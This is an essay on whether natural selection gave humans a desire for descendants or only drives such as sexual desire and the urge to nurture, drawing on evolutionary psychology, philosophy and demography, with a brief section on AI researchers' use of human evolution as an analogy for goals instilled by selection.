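# Did Evolution Give Humans a Desire to Live On Through Descendants?

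## Six desires that could lead people to have children

Every living person descends from an unbroken line of ancestors who had children. Throughout that time, natural selection, the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring, has acted on human motives. It may have given people a desire for their own line to continue after them, or only sexual desire, tenderness towards infants and a few other motives that used to result in children. Evolutionary psychologists, anthropologists, demographers and philosophers have defended both views and several in between.

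The question is hard because, for most of human history, a desire for descendants would have led to much the same behaviour as a desire for sex and a love of babies. A woman 50,000 years ago might have liked sex and loved whatever baby she was nursing, while her neighbour did the same things because she wanted grandchildren. Neither had reliable contraception, so both got pregnant, and both fed and guarded their infants. We can learn something from bones and genes about how many children survived, but almost nothing about what their parents wanted.

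### Why a trait spread, and how it works

Biologists commonly distinguish ultimate explanations from proximate mechanisms. An ultimate explanation accounts for why natural selection favoured a trait, while a proximate mechanism is the hormone, feeling, desire or thought that directly produces the behaviour. The zoologist Ernst Mayr illustrated the difference in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961) by asking why a warbler at a summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The ultimate causes were that the bird eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that its species had evolved a genetic constitution that responds to the season. The proximate causes were that the days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and that a cold air mass had just come through.

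Mayr accepted that the bird acts purposefully, much as a programmed computer does, but denied that selection has any purpose. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, points out that on this account we can explain everything the warbler does without assuming that it has the goal of reproducing. Woodford also describes a school of biologists, with Alan Grafen as the main example, who hold that fitness really is the organism's aim, because selection has fitted all its parts together to serve that end. But this is a claim about how the parts work together, and it leaves open what, if anything, the animal wants.

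Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each kind of explanation in two. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) sets out the resulting questions in a grid, with mechanism and individual development on the proximate side and evolutionary history and adaptive significance on the other. In *Why Do We Do What We Do?* (2024), the anthropologist Ruth Mace answers all four for a crying baby. The baby is hungry; crying is innate rather than learned; all primates have a distress call; and crying makes her mother feed her more, which improves her chance of survival. All four answers can be true at once. Similarly, "because they fell in love" and "because it spread their genes" can both be true explanations of why people had children.

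What selection favours is not quite the number of one's own children, either. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe inclusive fitness as an individual's influence on the transmission of its genes, through its own reproduction and through that of its relatives. The biologist William Hamilton supplied the bookkeeping. Start with the offspring an individual produces. Take away whatever it owes to unusual help or harm from its neighbours. Then add the extra offspring that its own help allowed those neighbours to raise, after multiplying them by relatedness, *r*, which is one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. The subtraction ensures that no baby counts twice, once for its mother and once for the aunt who fed it. If an act costs the helper *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* extra ones, selection favours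 it when

*rb* > *c*

A woman who forgoes one child to help her full sister gets more copies of her genes into the next generation, on average, if the sister raises more than two extra children as a result. A woman can therefore succeed by this measure without having children of her own.

Wild and West defend this measure against a rival, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits that an individual receives from others. That dispute is about how to calculate fitness. For human motives, the important point is that selection leads organisms to look *as if* something had designed them to maximise fitness (Wild and West's italics).

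People can behave almost as if they wanted as many surviving descendants as possible without anyone aiming at it. Mace recounts the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones's study of births among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa. Short gaps between births raised infant mortality, while very long gaps meant fewer births in a lifetime. He calculated that the best compromise was a baby about every four years, which matched the median gap in Nancy Howell's records of the same population. He proposed that the strain of carrying and breast-feeding infants held back ovulation, and that taboos discouraged sex for a couple of years after a birth. When some !Kung settled in cattle camps, where mothers could leave small children behind, the gaps shortened, though better food or less sexually transmitted disease may also have contributed. None of this requires a wish for descendants, but a !Kung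 mother who had that wish and planned well would have spaced her births the same way, so the spacing can't settle whether mothers had it.

A cruder example comes from birds. A cuckoo chick clears the host's eggs or young out of the nest, and the foster parents then raise an animal genetically unrelated to them (*Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*). Times Higher Education reported that Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble at Cambridge had found part of the mechanism. When they replaced the host's brood with a single blackbird chick, the parents brought it one chick's share of food. When they added a recording of a cuckoo chick's call, the parents brought enough for a whole brood. The call therefore has a large effect on feeding, at least among the cuckoo's usual hosts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of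 Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, and the males fed their young less often. Not all hosts are so easily fooled, and *Ejecting chick cheats* describes as misleading the old belief that hosts cannot tell alien chicks from their own.

The cuckoo case shows only that feeding a chick does not require a wish for offspring. The duped parents may still have that wish, since a bird that wanted offspring but was bad at spotting impostors would feed the cuckoo too. People make better subjects because they can knowingly care for someone else's child or take a pill that prevents conception.

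### One desire at a time

At least six different desires could have led people to have or raise children. In real people these desires mix, and a single act can serve several of them. We can tell them apart by imagining someone who has only one.

Someone with only *the desire for sex* would look for partners and take any easy precaution against pregnancy. They would see a pregnancy as an accident and the baby as a nuisance. Before contraception, accidental pregnancies would still have kept happening. The Conversation's *Maternal instinct and biology* describes a thought experiment in which people with an inherited indifference to sex join a population that enjoys it. Those who abstain leave no children to inherit the indifference. Selection can therefore keep births going through the enjoyment of sex, without an inherited preference for children.

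*The desire to care for a child who is present* starts only when a person encounters a child. A person with only this desire would never try to have a child and would not miss having one. But if they were given a crying baby, they would feed it, and after a month they would fight to keep it. They would care for an orphaned nephew as readily as a son. A familiar example is a man who never wanted children and now dotes on his partner's daughter. Hormones are part of the mechanism in mammals. The Conversation describes virgin mice that could learn to respond to pups' distress calls only after injections of oxytocin.

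*The desire to have a child*, which people call "baby fever", is a separate desire because it can arise before there is any baby to look at. It concerns a child who does not exist yet, or who belongs to no one yet, and it can keep a person trying fertility treatment or adoption through years of disappointment. Somebody who had this desire but no urge to nurture would go to great trouble to become a parent and then leave the child to a nurse. That person might be satisfied with one child and would not care whether that child had children. The Conversation leaves open whether baby fever owes more to genes or to culture.

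*The desire for a continuing line of descendants* differs from simply wanting a child, because having children but no grandchildren would frustrate it. Scientific American's *Is the Meaning of Your Life to Make Babies?* raises this problem for anyone who finds life's meaning in perpetuating a lineage. Someone with this desire alone would value children only for continuing the line, press them to marry, and prefer a dull son with four children to a brilliant daughter with none. Who counts as a descendant depends on the rule of descent the person accepts. An adopted heir may satisfy a rule based on the family name, but not one based on blood.

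*The desire to leave something of oneself behind*, or perpetuation desire, is the wish that something of oneself should continue after death, through children or otherwise. A person with only this desire would choose whatever lasted longest and carried most of them, whether a book, a group of pupils, a building or, if nothing better were available, a family. A Scientific American essay lists Jane Austen, Vincent van Gogh and Florence Nightingale among people without biological children. All three left a great deal behind, whether or not they set out to. Descendants serve this desire rather poorly. The same essay describes an imagined great-great-grandchild who has your brown eyes and blood type but no other trait anyone could trace to you. On average, such a child carries a sixteenth of your genes.

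That sixteenth would still matter to someone with *the desire to spread one's genes*. Such a person would donate sperm or eggs wherever a clinic accepted them, and ask only how many children resulted. They would see no point in adopting a stranger's baby, would value two nieces as much as one daughter, and would not care whether anybody remembered them. Nobody could have had this desire, under that description, before the concept of a gene existed. Few people behave this way now; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists not donating sperm or eggs among the ordinary ways people pass up chances to reproduce.

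This last desire is easy to confuse with an ultimate explanation. Selection favoured every evolved desire, including the taste for sugar, because it helped genes get copied. But a person can like sugar or babies without wanting to copy their genes.

Sexual desire and the urge to care for a child who is present are drives, meaning that particular cues trigger them. A line of descendants, a lasting trace and copies of one's genes are abstract goals, which a person has to have in mind and can then plan for by whatever means work. The wish to have a child could be either a drive or a goal, and much of the argument is about which. Drives and goals can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Contraception lets people satisfy the drive for sex without having children, but a person whose goal is descendants can use it to choose when to have them. Theorists who call humans "adaptation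 executers", organisms that do not aim at reproduction but run mechanisms that served it in the past, expect that people have children mostly because of drives.

### Procreation as a bid for immortality

Plato's *Symposium* offers a single motive for all of this. In it, Socrates reports a lesson from a wise woman, Diotima of Mantinea, who says that love is the desire to possess the good for ever. She argues that whoever wants this must also want immortality, and that a mortal creature can come near it only by reproducing, which leaves a new existence in place of the old. She adds that even a single life continues in this way. A person's hair, flesh, bones and blood are always changing, and so are their opinions and knowledge, yet we call them the same person.

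Diotima notices that birds and beasts are also in agony with desire and will starve or die for their young, though they cannot be acting from reason, as humans might. She answers that "the mortal nature is seeking as far as is possible to be everlasting", which gives the animals a purpose but doesn't explain how it moves them. Mayr's distinction removes this difficulty, because selection can favour an animal's passion for its young because of the results, even if the animal has no idea of them.

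Diotima then turns from children to fame. She says that Achilles and Alcestis died for a name that would outlast them, and that people run greater risks for fame than they would for their children. She thinks anyone who considers Homer would rather have offspring like his poems than ordinary human ones. Plato is right that the perpetuation desire can compete with the desire for children. But he treats sexual longing, devotion to the young, the hope of being remembered, and the making of poems and laws as higher and lower forms of one love. Scholars still disagree about whether even the philosopher in the dialogue attains anything beyond "vicarious self-perpetuation", a phrase from R. Hackforth, whom Dyson (2015) discusses in *Immortality and Procreation in Plato's Symposium*.

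Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, extends the idea to every living thing. He says that the most natural act of a mature animal or plant is to produce another like itself, so that it may share in the eternal and divine as far as its nature allows. Nothing perishable can last for ever as the same individual, so it continues through offspring of the same kind. Aristotle calls sharing in the eternal and divine the goal towards which all things strive. But he also holds that plants have only the power of nutrition, which includes reproduction, and that desire requires sensation, which plants lack, so on his account plants strive for this goal without desiring anything.

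That makes Aristotle's striving more like an account of what reproduction is for than a description of a motive. In *Aristotle on the Unity of the Nutritive and Reproductive Functions*, Coates and Lennox (2020) similarly read him as saying that feeding and reproduction both aim to preserve the form, life and being of the individual organism. Such an aim is compatible with any or none of the six desires, and neither philosopher gives a way to tell which of them a parent has.

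Diotima counted poems as children, and the economist Robin Hanson makes a similar claim about artificial minds. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future ones are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake". Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports a more personal version from the host of a Silicon Valley dinner, who told AI workers there that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about reproducing biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead.

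Whether people would favour such successor minds, meaning artificial minds or computer-run copies of human ones that take humanity's place, depends on which of the six desires they have. Sexual desire gives them no reason to. A successor mind would not satisfy a couple who long for a baby, or anyone who wants to spread their genes, since it has no DNA. People might feel the urge to care for a child who is present towards a machine too, as the foster parents do towards the cuckoo, but only because it had the right face and cry. A person who wants a continuing line would first have to accept that a machine can belong to it. The perpetuation desire is the only one that a successor mind could satisfy as it is, perhaps better than a child could, but only if the mind carried on something of that particular person.

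## The argument that selection built drives and no goal of reproducing

Sexual desire and love of infants might have been enough to keep humans reproducing, so selection need not have added a wish for descendants. Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, made the best-known argument of this kind. They were arguing with colleagues who studied behaviour by its effects on reproduction. Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested that the different social systems within a species all follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Austin Hughes had written that people can assess their social situation and work out, with reasonable certainty, which behaviour will do most for their inclusive fitness.

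Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that people are adaptation executers. Suppose Susan salts her eggs. A researcher who sees people as fitness maximisers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what taste for salt people have inherited, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt when the taste evolved. Susan may gain nothing from the salt today, and she does not salt her eggs in order to have more grandchildren.

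### Nobody can see their own fitness

An earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), starts from the fact that all the selection that shaped a person's genes happened in earlier generations. Selection could favour a response only to something that recurred in ancestors' lives and that their nervous systems could detect, which Tooby and Cosmides call a cue. Nightfall, for example, regularly meant that people could not see an ambush coming. Ancestors who became more cautious after dark tended to do better, whether or not they understood why.

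Fitness itself has no such cue. The effect of an act on a person's fitness depends on what happens to children, nieces and grandchildren decades later. A woman choosing between two suitors can't see how many grandchildren she would have by each, though she can see which of them is healthy and which shares his food. Trial and error won't help her much, because the results come too late. Learning by trial and error also requires some standard of success. Success at judging distances has nothing in common with success at avoiding incest or infection, except that both tend to raise fitness, which she can't observe. Selection requires no prediction, because the designs that happened to work left more copies over thousands of generations.

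A person whose only goal was to reproduce would not know what to do next, either. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a creature that has only 100 actions to choose from each minute. Over two minutes it has 10,000 possible sequences of behaviour, over six minutes a trillion, and over an hour 10¹²⁰. It can't work out where each one leads, so it needs something to rule out nearly all of them in advance. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares Dunbar's rule to a chess program that consists only of the instruction "win". He credits the comparison to the anthropologist Paul Turke, whom he argues against in that paper.

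Tooby and Cosmides conclude from these premises that the mind must contain many specific mechanisms, for tasks such as choosing food, recognising faces, judging mates, avoiding incest and noticing when a child needs help. Some of these mechanisms pursue goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". But Tooby and Cosmides think that a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computing system, and they cite Symons in support, including his chapter in the same 1992 book. Symons's sketch of human motives in *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979) lists pleasure, self-esteem, status, sexual partners, sympathy and the ability to imagine different futures and plan for them. Children are not on the list, although he says he meant the passage as a literary description, not a testable theory.

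The claim of impossibility rests on the argument that the same cue can indicate different things in different environments. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups from infancy on Israeli kibbutzim later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by an evolved mechanism that dampens desire between people who spent their early years together. Among foragers, those people were usually siblings, but on the kibbutz they were suitable partners. Any cue that indicates a sibling in one environment will indicate a stranger in another, so a decision rule that had to maximise fitness in every possible environment couldn't rely on any cue and could only guess.

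This argument shows that a perfect maximiser could not exist, but no animal has to succeed in every possible environment. An animal that tried to rear as many children as it could, and did so fairly well in the places where its ancestors had lived, would still have the goal. The chess comparison has a similar weakness. A program that contained only "win" would be useless, but working chess programs do contain a test for checkmate, along with everything else they need. The more serious obstacle to a goal of fitness is that people can't observe their inclusive fitness, whereas a chess program can detect checkmate from the position. People can count their children, though, which suggests that a wish for children is much easier to build.

 

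A weaker claim is that individuals only behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020) points out that work on kin selection has produced many successful analyses but no formal proof that we should expect even this.

### From ripe fruit to saccharin

The taste for sugar, which Eliezer Yudkowsky traces in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, shows how a mechanism can outlast its usefulness. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce and sweetness was a good sign of them. People who liked sweet things ate more fruit, stored more energy and had more surviving children, until everyone had the taste. People inherited a sensor on the tongue connected to the brain's reward circuits, so eating something sweet makes them want more food like it.

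That sensor works the same way today, when ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. A person craves chocolate, plans how to get some, eats it, puts on weight, goes on fewer dates and ends up with fewer children, all because of a taste that spread by helping our ancestors have more. Tooby and Cosmides use the example of saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no calories, so the cue comes with none of the benefit.

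Sexual attraction works in a similar way. Symons argues that selection could not have made men respond directly to a woman's age or fertility, because neither is directly visible. It could only have made them respond to features of the face and body that used to accompany fertility. Photographs can now show those features when no woman is present, and men still find the pictures appealing.

In Tooby and Cosmides's view, human intelligence doesn't correct for this. They agree that people evolved an ability to plan, but a planner needs goals and a way to recognise when it has reached them, and they think both come from the same ancestral cues. Planning therefore makes people better at getting chocolate without leading them to ask whether eating it still helps them reproduce.

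Unlike Tooby and Cosmides, Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a creature that cared only about its inclusive fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures don't reproduce, and would give up sweets if it learned that they harmed it. He thinks evolution didn't produce such a creature because animals could learn from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. They could not foresee that eating fat in autumn would help them mate in spring, so selection made eating it rewarding. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, it took only a small change for them to reason about how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the brain, and selection works by small changes to what is already there.

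This argument is better than the one from impossibility because it needs only a plausible history, but it also proves less. If selection could add planning to an existing set of rewards, it could perhaps also have added a reward for having a child or seeing a grandchild, without rebuilding anything.

### Symons and Turke on counting children

Symons and Turke also disagreed about how to study the evolution of the mind. Turke thought researchers could learn about it by checking whether people's behaviour increases their reproductive success today. Symons replied that this tells them very little. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would try to understand eyesight by counting the children in each group. Such counts can even mislead, because even if fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers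 may have fewer children than people who never fell ill.

One of their test cases was Napoleon Chagnon's finding that, among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of the same age. Turke read this as support for an evolved strategy of seeking a reputation for fierceness. Symons objected that Chagnon had compared killers with non-killers and had not measured reputation. More importantly, he thought almost any mind could have produced the correlation. Chagnon had assumed only that people copy successful behaviour and pursue whatever their culture admires.

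The same caution applies to birth rates. Tooby and Cosmides note that the human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people have on average reproduced very successfully. But farming, public health and medicine account for most or all of that growth, so it isn't evidence of whether anyone wanted more children. Likewise, a fall in births alone doesn't show that people have no evolved wish for children. They may have the wish but act on a different one, or the wish may respond to cues that modern life has changed.

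Symons does use low fertility as evidence, but he considers what couples want as well as how many children they have. He observes that most couples in rich countries know of people much like themselves who have very large families, and that few want to imitate them. This is strong evidence against a desire for as many children as possible, but hardly any evidence against a desire for one or two.

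### Two meanings of "in order to"

The philosopher David Buller, in his essay *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, accused evolutionary psychologists of accepting that nobody consciously aims at fitness but supposing that everyone does so unconsciously. Ed Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist at Santa Barbara, reprints the essay in *Response to Buller* and answers it point by point. He agrees that it is a mistake to suppose this, but denies that many of his colleagues do.

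Buller traces the confusion to the phrase "in order to", which can describe a motive or a function. If I go to the freezer in order to get ice cream, the phrase describes my motive, because the thought of ice cream partly causes me to go. If a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into heat, the phrase describes the function of the killing. Killing cubs had that effect in the past, and lions that did it left more offspring as a result.

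Confusion arises when a writer treats the reason selection favoured a desire as a motive behind it. Robin Baker and Mark Bellis reported that women were more likely to have sex outside their main relationship around ovulation. Buller reads them as saying that a woman's desire for her lover expresses an unconscious motive to get better genes for a child. He says her only motive is her desire for her lover. Better genes may help explain why selection favoured such desires, but she doesn't have to be seeking them. Hagen agrees, saying that a woman may want the best-looking man she can find without intending to get his genes.

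Buller also argues that if people unconsciously wanted as many children as possible, more men would "accidentally" lose their condoms and more women would forget their pills. A defender could reply that the specialised mechanisms pursuing this goal have failed in a modern environment. Buller answers that selection would then have favoured a mind that turns to general reasoning whenever a specialised mechanism keeps failing. General reasoning doesn't take over and lead people to have babies, so he concludes that there was no hidden goal. People want sex and love, they are loyal to those they love, and they care deeply about their children's welfare.

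Hagen rejects the idea that a general reasoner evolved to step in. Some mechanisms may work with abstract ideas, and others may set priorities, such as running from a tiger before eating fruit, but he insists that each evolved to do a particular job. He thinks nobody maximises fitness for a simpler reason, which is that calculating it would require knowing the future.

Buller's premise has another problem, whichever of them is right about general reasoning. A mind can pass on a problem only if it notices that something has failed. Before contraception, sex seldom failed to produce children in the way it does for a couple on the pill, so selection had little chance to prepare minds for that kind of failure. But some ancestral couples must have had sex for years without a baby, and they almost certainly noticed. Those who responded by finding another partner might have left more children than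 those who did nothing. If selection ever favoured a mind that takes over when sex fails to produce a child, the result would look a lot like a wish for a child.

Buller and Hagen also disagree about a case from the Yanomamö. Yanomamö custom forbade a woman to have sex from the time she knew she was pregnant until she had weaned the child, and some young couples killed their infants so that they could have sex again sooner. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who had found that parents almost always killed infants in circumstances where it served the parents' fitness, thought this case contradicted evolutionary theory. Buller thinks it is puzzling only if one assumes that sexual desire serves a higher goal of reproducing. Hagen thinks the puzzle is real, because one would expect selection to make love for a child stronger than the desire for sex. In both accounts, two drives compete and the one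 that serves reproduction less well wins, because people have no overall goal of reproducing that could decide between them.

Hagen points out that people are sometimes wrong about their own motives. A man who is angry that his partner went out may say that she broke a promise to cook dinner, when anyone else can see that he is jealous. So a person who denies wanting descendants could still want them, but showing that this desire would have been useful to ancestors is no evidence that the person has it.

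### Would you die for your genes?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses humans as a warning about AI, since a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants others. He makes his case with three thought experiments. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that serves your fitness better. Next, he asks whether you would object if your children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. In the third, someone offers to kill you at once and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared only about inclusive fitness would gladly accept this last offer, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent.

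Several readers were unconvinced. One, who was married with a child, said he would consider giving up his enjoyment of what he saw to have ten more children with his wife, provided that she had no pain and they had enough money. He also said he did care whether his children had genomes. Another pointed out that accepting such offers, or even being known to consider them, would harm a person's reputation and so their fitness. A creature that really maximised fitness might therefore refuse them.

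Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected to the question about genomes. He argued that the history of selection is equally compatible with a process that favours genes and one that favours any pattern of information that gets copied. If so, a parent who doesn't mind silicon children hasn't necessarily turned away from what evolution was selecting for. This objection is weaker than it looks when the question is about motives, because how broadly biologists define fitness doesn't change what the parent wants.

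Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote a rebuttal, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She knew people, most of them women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Another reader, Ben Pace, thought that real maximisers would eagerly use any technology that let them have hundreds of thousands of children. Rob Bensinger asked whether the people she described would be tempted to raise many poor and unhappy children if that led to more grandchildren, or would be revolted by the idea. Tekofsky later withdrew the essay because she decided she had counted people as maximisers when they were only pursuing something related to fitness, and not very efficiently.

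Her friends may still be good evidence that some people have an abstract goal of having children. A woman who plans her career, her marriage and her savings around the children she hopes to have is pursuing such a goal, even if she would turn down 100,000 babies. Refusing Soares's last offer doesn't show that someone lacks this goal, because accepting it would mean giving up everything else they value, including their own life and the chance to know their children. Many parents who would die to save a child they love could consistently refuse a deal in which they die and a stranger made from their atoms fills the world with their genes. Soares agrees that many people care a great deal about having children, but says this is no objection to his claim.

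### Can genes point at an idea?

Turner gives a separate reason to doubt that selection could give people a desire for anything as abstract as descendants. Genes help to wire the brain before it has learned anything. They can build a blink reflex because the eye and the eyelid muscles develop in predictable places. But a person has to learn what death is, and the idea will probably not take shape in the same place in every brain. Genes therefore can't wire up a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, someone thinks about death, so they can't directly attach fear to that idea. The same would apply to the idea of one's family continuing for centuries.

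On this view, selection has to work through simpler things that genes can specify, such as pain, sweetness or the sight of a face, which then influence what a person learns to value. Turner illustrates this limit with an invented example in which frogs learn from experience that a certain underwater current is deadly, but the current leaves no sign that their senses can detect directly. Selection may be unable to attach fear to what the frogs have learned, but it might still make them avoid the kind of water where such currents occur, if that water looks or feels different.

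Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, bases part of his reply on behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences relate to differences between people. Twin studies find that religious and political values are partly heritable, meaning that some of the variation between people goes with variation in their genes, so genes must somehow be able to influence abstract values. Miller adds that a new genetic variant makes a slightly different brain and spreads if the people who have it leave more offspring, so genes never have to find anything in a finished brain. Fingers develop even though nobody can trace all the steps by which thousands of genes build them. Miller thinks that if Turner's argument worked, it would also rule out spines and retinas.

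Turner accepts that selection can favour people who reliably end up afraid of death, but asks how it does so. The comparison with spines doesn't help Miller much here, because a child will grow a spine without being taught what one is, but cannot want great-grandchildren without learning what they are. Heritability doesn't answer the question either, since genes might affect how anxious or conformist people are, and those traits might then affect their religion. Tooby and Cosmides point out a further problem with using heritability as evidence of what selection designed. Selection tends to remove variation in the traits it consistently favours, so high heritability usually means the part that varies is *not* an adaptation.

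Still, Miller's reply defeats the strongest version of the claim. Selection can favour people who readily learn the idea of descendants and come to care about it, without having to locate the idea itself. This requires only a predisposition that produces such people often enough in the settings where they grow up.

For that to happen, ancestors first had to have some such idea. In the discussion of Soares's post, Quintin Pope argued that they had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could never favour brains that learned to value it. James Payor answered that ancestors probably did think about the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and said that he valued some of these things himself. Pope replied that these ideas were related to fitness but not the same thing, and agreed that people are more likely to value them. If the question is whether people evolved to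 want descendants, this is a substantial concession, because someone in the Stone Age could well have envied a rival's many grandchildren without having a concept of inclusive fitness.

### What the argument leaves open

The case against a built-in goal of fitness is strong. People can't observe fitness, their ancestors had no concept of it, and they routinely give it up for things they like better. These objections are much weaker against a wish for a child. Babies, pregnant women and childless couples in every generation provided plenty of cues for such a wish, and a person can easily tell whether it has come true. The wish also doesn't have to guide behaviour alone, since sexual desire, affection and ordinary knowledge can guide it too.

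A wish to continue one's line or leave a legacy is harder to explain. Our ancestors could see their grandchildren, but they could not see whether their line or legacy lasted after they died. But they could hear how others spoke about the dead, and they had good reason to care about their reputation while alive. A concern for how one will be remembered might have grown out of that, without selection favouring it separately.

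The fact that these desires could have evolved is no reason to think they did. Tooby and Cosmides ask anyone who proposes an evolved mechanism to show what problem it solved. If sex already produced babies and tenderness already kept them alive, selection would have favored a wish for children only if it made some further difference, perhaps by leading a childless person to look for a new partner or by persuading parents to keep a newborn in a bad year. That difference could have been small. Symons notes that effects too small for researchers to detect can matter a great deal over evolutionary time. But the difference would have depended on how far people could plan to have children, and therefore on when they learned that sex leads to pregnancy.

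## Theories of a need to nurture, a planning mind and a legacy drive

People who know that sex causes pregnancy can avoid having children by avoiding sex, which an animal without that knowledge cannot do. Pregnancy and birth were dangerous in the Stone Age, and a mother who was still carrying a toddler had good reason to dread another baby. If she knew how pregnancy happened, she could refuse her partner or limit them to sexual acts that wouldn't make her pregnant. Women who often did this would have left fewer descendants, unless the children they did have survived much better. Selection should therefore have favoured people whose foresight did not reduce their births too much. Nobody knows when our ancestors learned that sex causes pregnancy, so we can't say how long selection has had to act on the effects of that knowledge.

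A desire for children would have solved this problem, but so would several other things. Researchers have proposed theories ranging from one that needs no such desire to one in which people had children partly to live on after death.

### Ovulation that women cannot detect

Female baboons show obvious physical changes around ovulation, whereas women who want to know their fertile days use charts and test strips. Biologists have mostly asked why men can't see when a woman is ovulating, but in 1979 Nancy Burley asked in the *American Naturalist* why women can't tell either. The Society for Menstrual Cycle Research's *Newsflash women threaten men* (2011) argues that researchers often cite Burley's paper but have forgotten its main conclusion.

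Burley argued that women who could tell when they were ovulating would have used the knowledge to avoid pregnancy. They could have done so by refusing sex for only a few days each month, while women who couldn't tell would have had to give up sex almost entirely. Few would have done that, so most would have kept having children whether they wanted them or not. The following year, Burley and the anthropologist Jerome Barkow examined the shift from many births per woman to few in *Human Fertility, Evolutionary Biology, and the Demographic Transition*.

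*Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* (2020) develops a model of Burley's hypothesis from three findings. Women generally can't identify their own fertile days accurately, the date of ovulation varies widely, and yet people send and receive signs of fertility without being aware of them. The paper treats this combination as a kind of self-deception. In the model, both the chance of conception and the importance of an unpredictable ovulation date depend on how much both partners want sex. The paper works out what would follow if Burley were right and leaves testing her hypothesis to later research.

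If the concealed ovulation hypothesis is right, it counts against a strong evolved wish for children. Women who wanted as many children as they could raise would have used a clear sign of ovulation to conceive, and would have gained nothing from losing it. The hypothesis still allows for a weaker wish, since a woman who longed for a first child might dread having a fifth.

The usual explanation for hidden ovulation is that it helped women keep a man around to share in raising the children. *Why did concealed ovulation evolve?*, an essay by a researcher who developed a rival theory, objects that females who advertised ovulation should have been better at attracting males, which makes it hard to see how concealment began. In the rival theory, women benefited from hiding their fertile days from other women, who might otherwise have attacked them. ASU News' *Competition among human females likely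 contributed to concealed ovulation* (2021) describes a computer simulation of interacting individuals that supports this idea.

Both rival explanations account for a woman's ignorance of her own fertile days only indirectly, perhaps on the grounds that a secret is easier to keep if one doesn't know it. Burley's explanation has a different weakness, which is that some other primates also conceal their fertile days but are unlikely to understand where their young come from. If our ancestors already had hidden ovulation before anyone understood pregnancy, foresight can't be why it first evolved, though it may partly explain why the trait lasted.

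The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that foresight is a problem for the view that evolution gave people a desire for sex but not for children. In Bet On It's *Why Have Kids?* he points out that people could have had sex without reproducing as soon as "cavemen figured out where babies come from". He adds that the American government issued condoms to a generation of men during the Second World War, who then produced the Baby Boom with their wives. He would expect the demand for children to be as resilient as the demand for food.

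The Baby Boom is good evidence that many couples in the 1940s and 1950s wanted children and were not just careless about sex. It doesn't show whether natural selection produced that wish or they picked it up from their neighbours. The argument about cavemen is weaker than it looks, because a way of having sex without pregnancy can be available and still be a poor substitute. Couples who resolve to be careful may not follow through, and if sexual desire usually won, foresight would have prevented few births. Caplan also admits that his reasoning predicts too much. By the same logic, people should respond to prosperity "by breeding like rabbits", and he finds it a real puzzle that they don't.

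### Foster's need to nurture

Sexual desire produces babies, but a human baby dies unless somebody looks after it for years. Foster (2000), in *The Limits to Low Fertility*, argues that people evolved a disposition to nurture the young, but no separate disposition to have children. In *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches*, the demographer Hobcraft reports that Foster builds on the point that sexual desire alone was enough to sustain births in traditional societies. Hobcraft contrasts this with a remark by Clarke and Low that evolutionary scholars would never ask why Americans want children, because these scholars treat genetic and lineage success as basic. Clarke and Low thus treat an ultimate explanation, which concerns why a trait evolved, as if it also established what people want.

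Foster says that people who have no baby often want one because humans, unlike other animals, can be aware of their disposition to nurture and turn it into a conscious motive. A girl who has enjoyed carrying her baby brother around can work out that she would enjoy a baby of her own. Twenty years later she can look for a husband or see a fertility doctor with that in mind. In Foster's account, selection produced only one of the six desires, the desire to care for a child who is present, and an intelligent person can reason from that to the desire to have a child.

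Foster's theory avoids the problem Alex Turner raises about how genes could attach value to an abstract idea. Genes would only have to make people respond strongly to an infant's face and cry, and people would learn the rest from experience. But a need to nurture would not give people any particular interest in a line of descendants. A woman with only this need might be glad of grandchildren, but only because she would have small children around her again.

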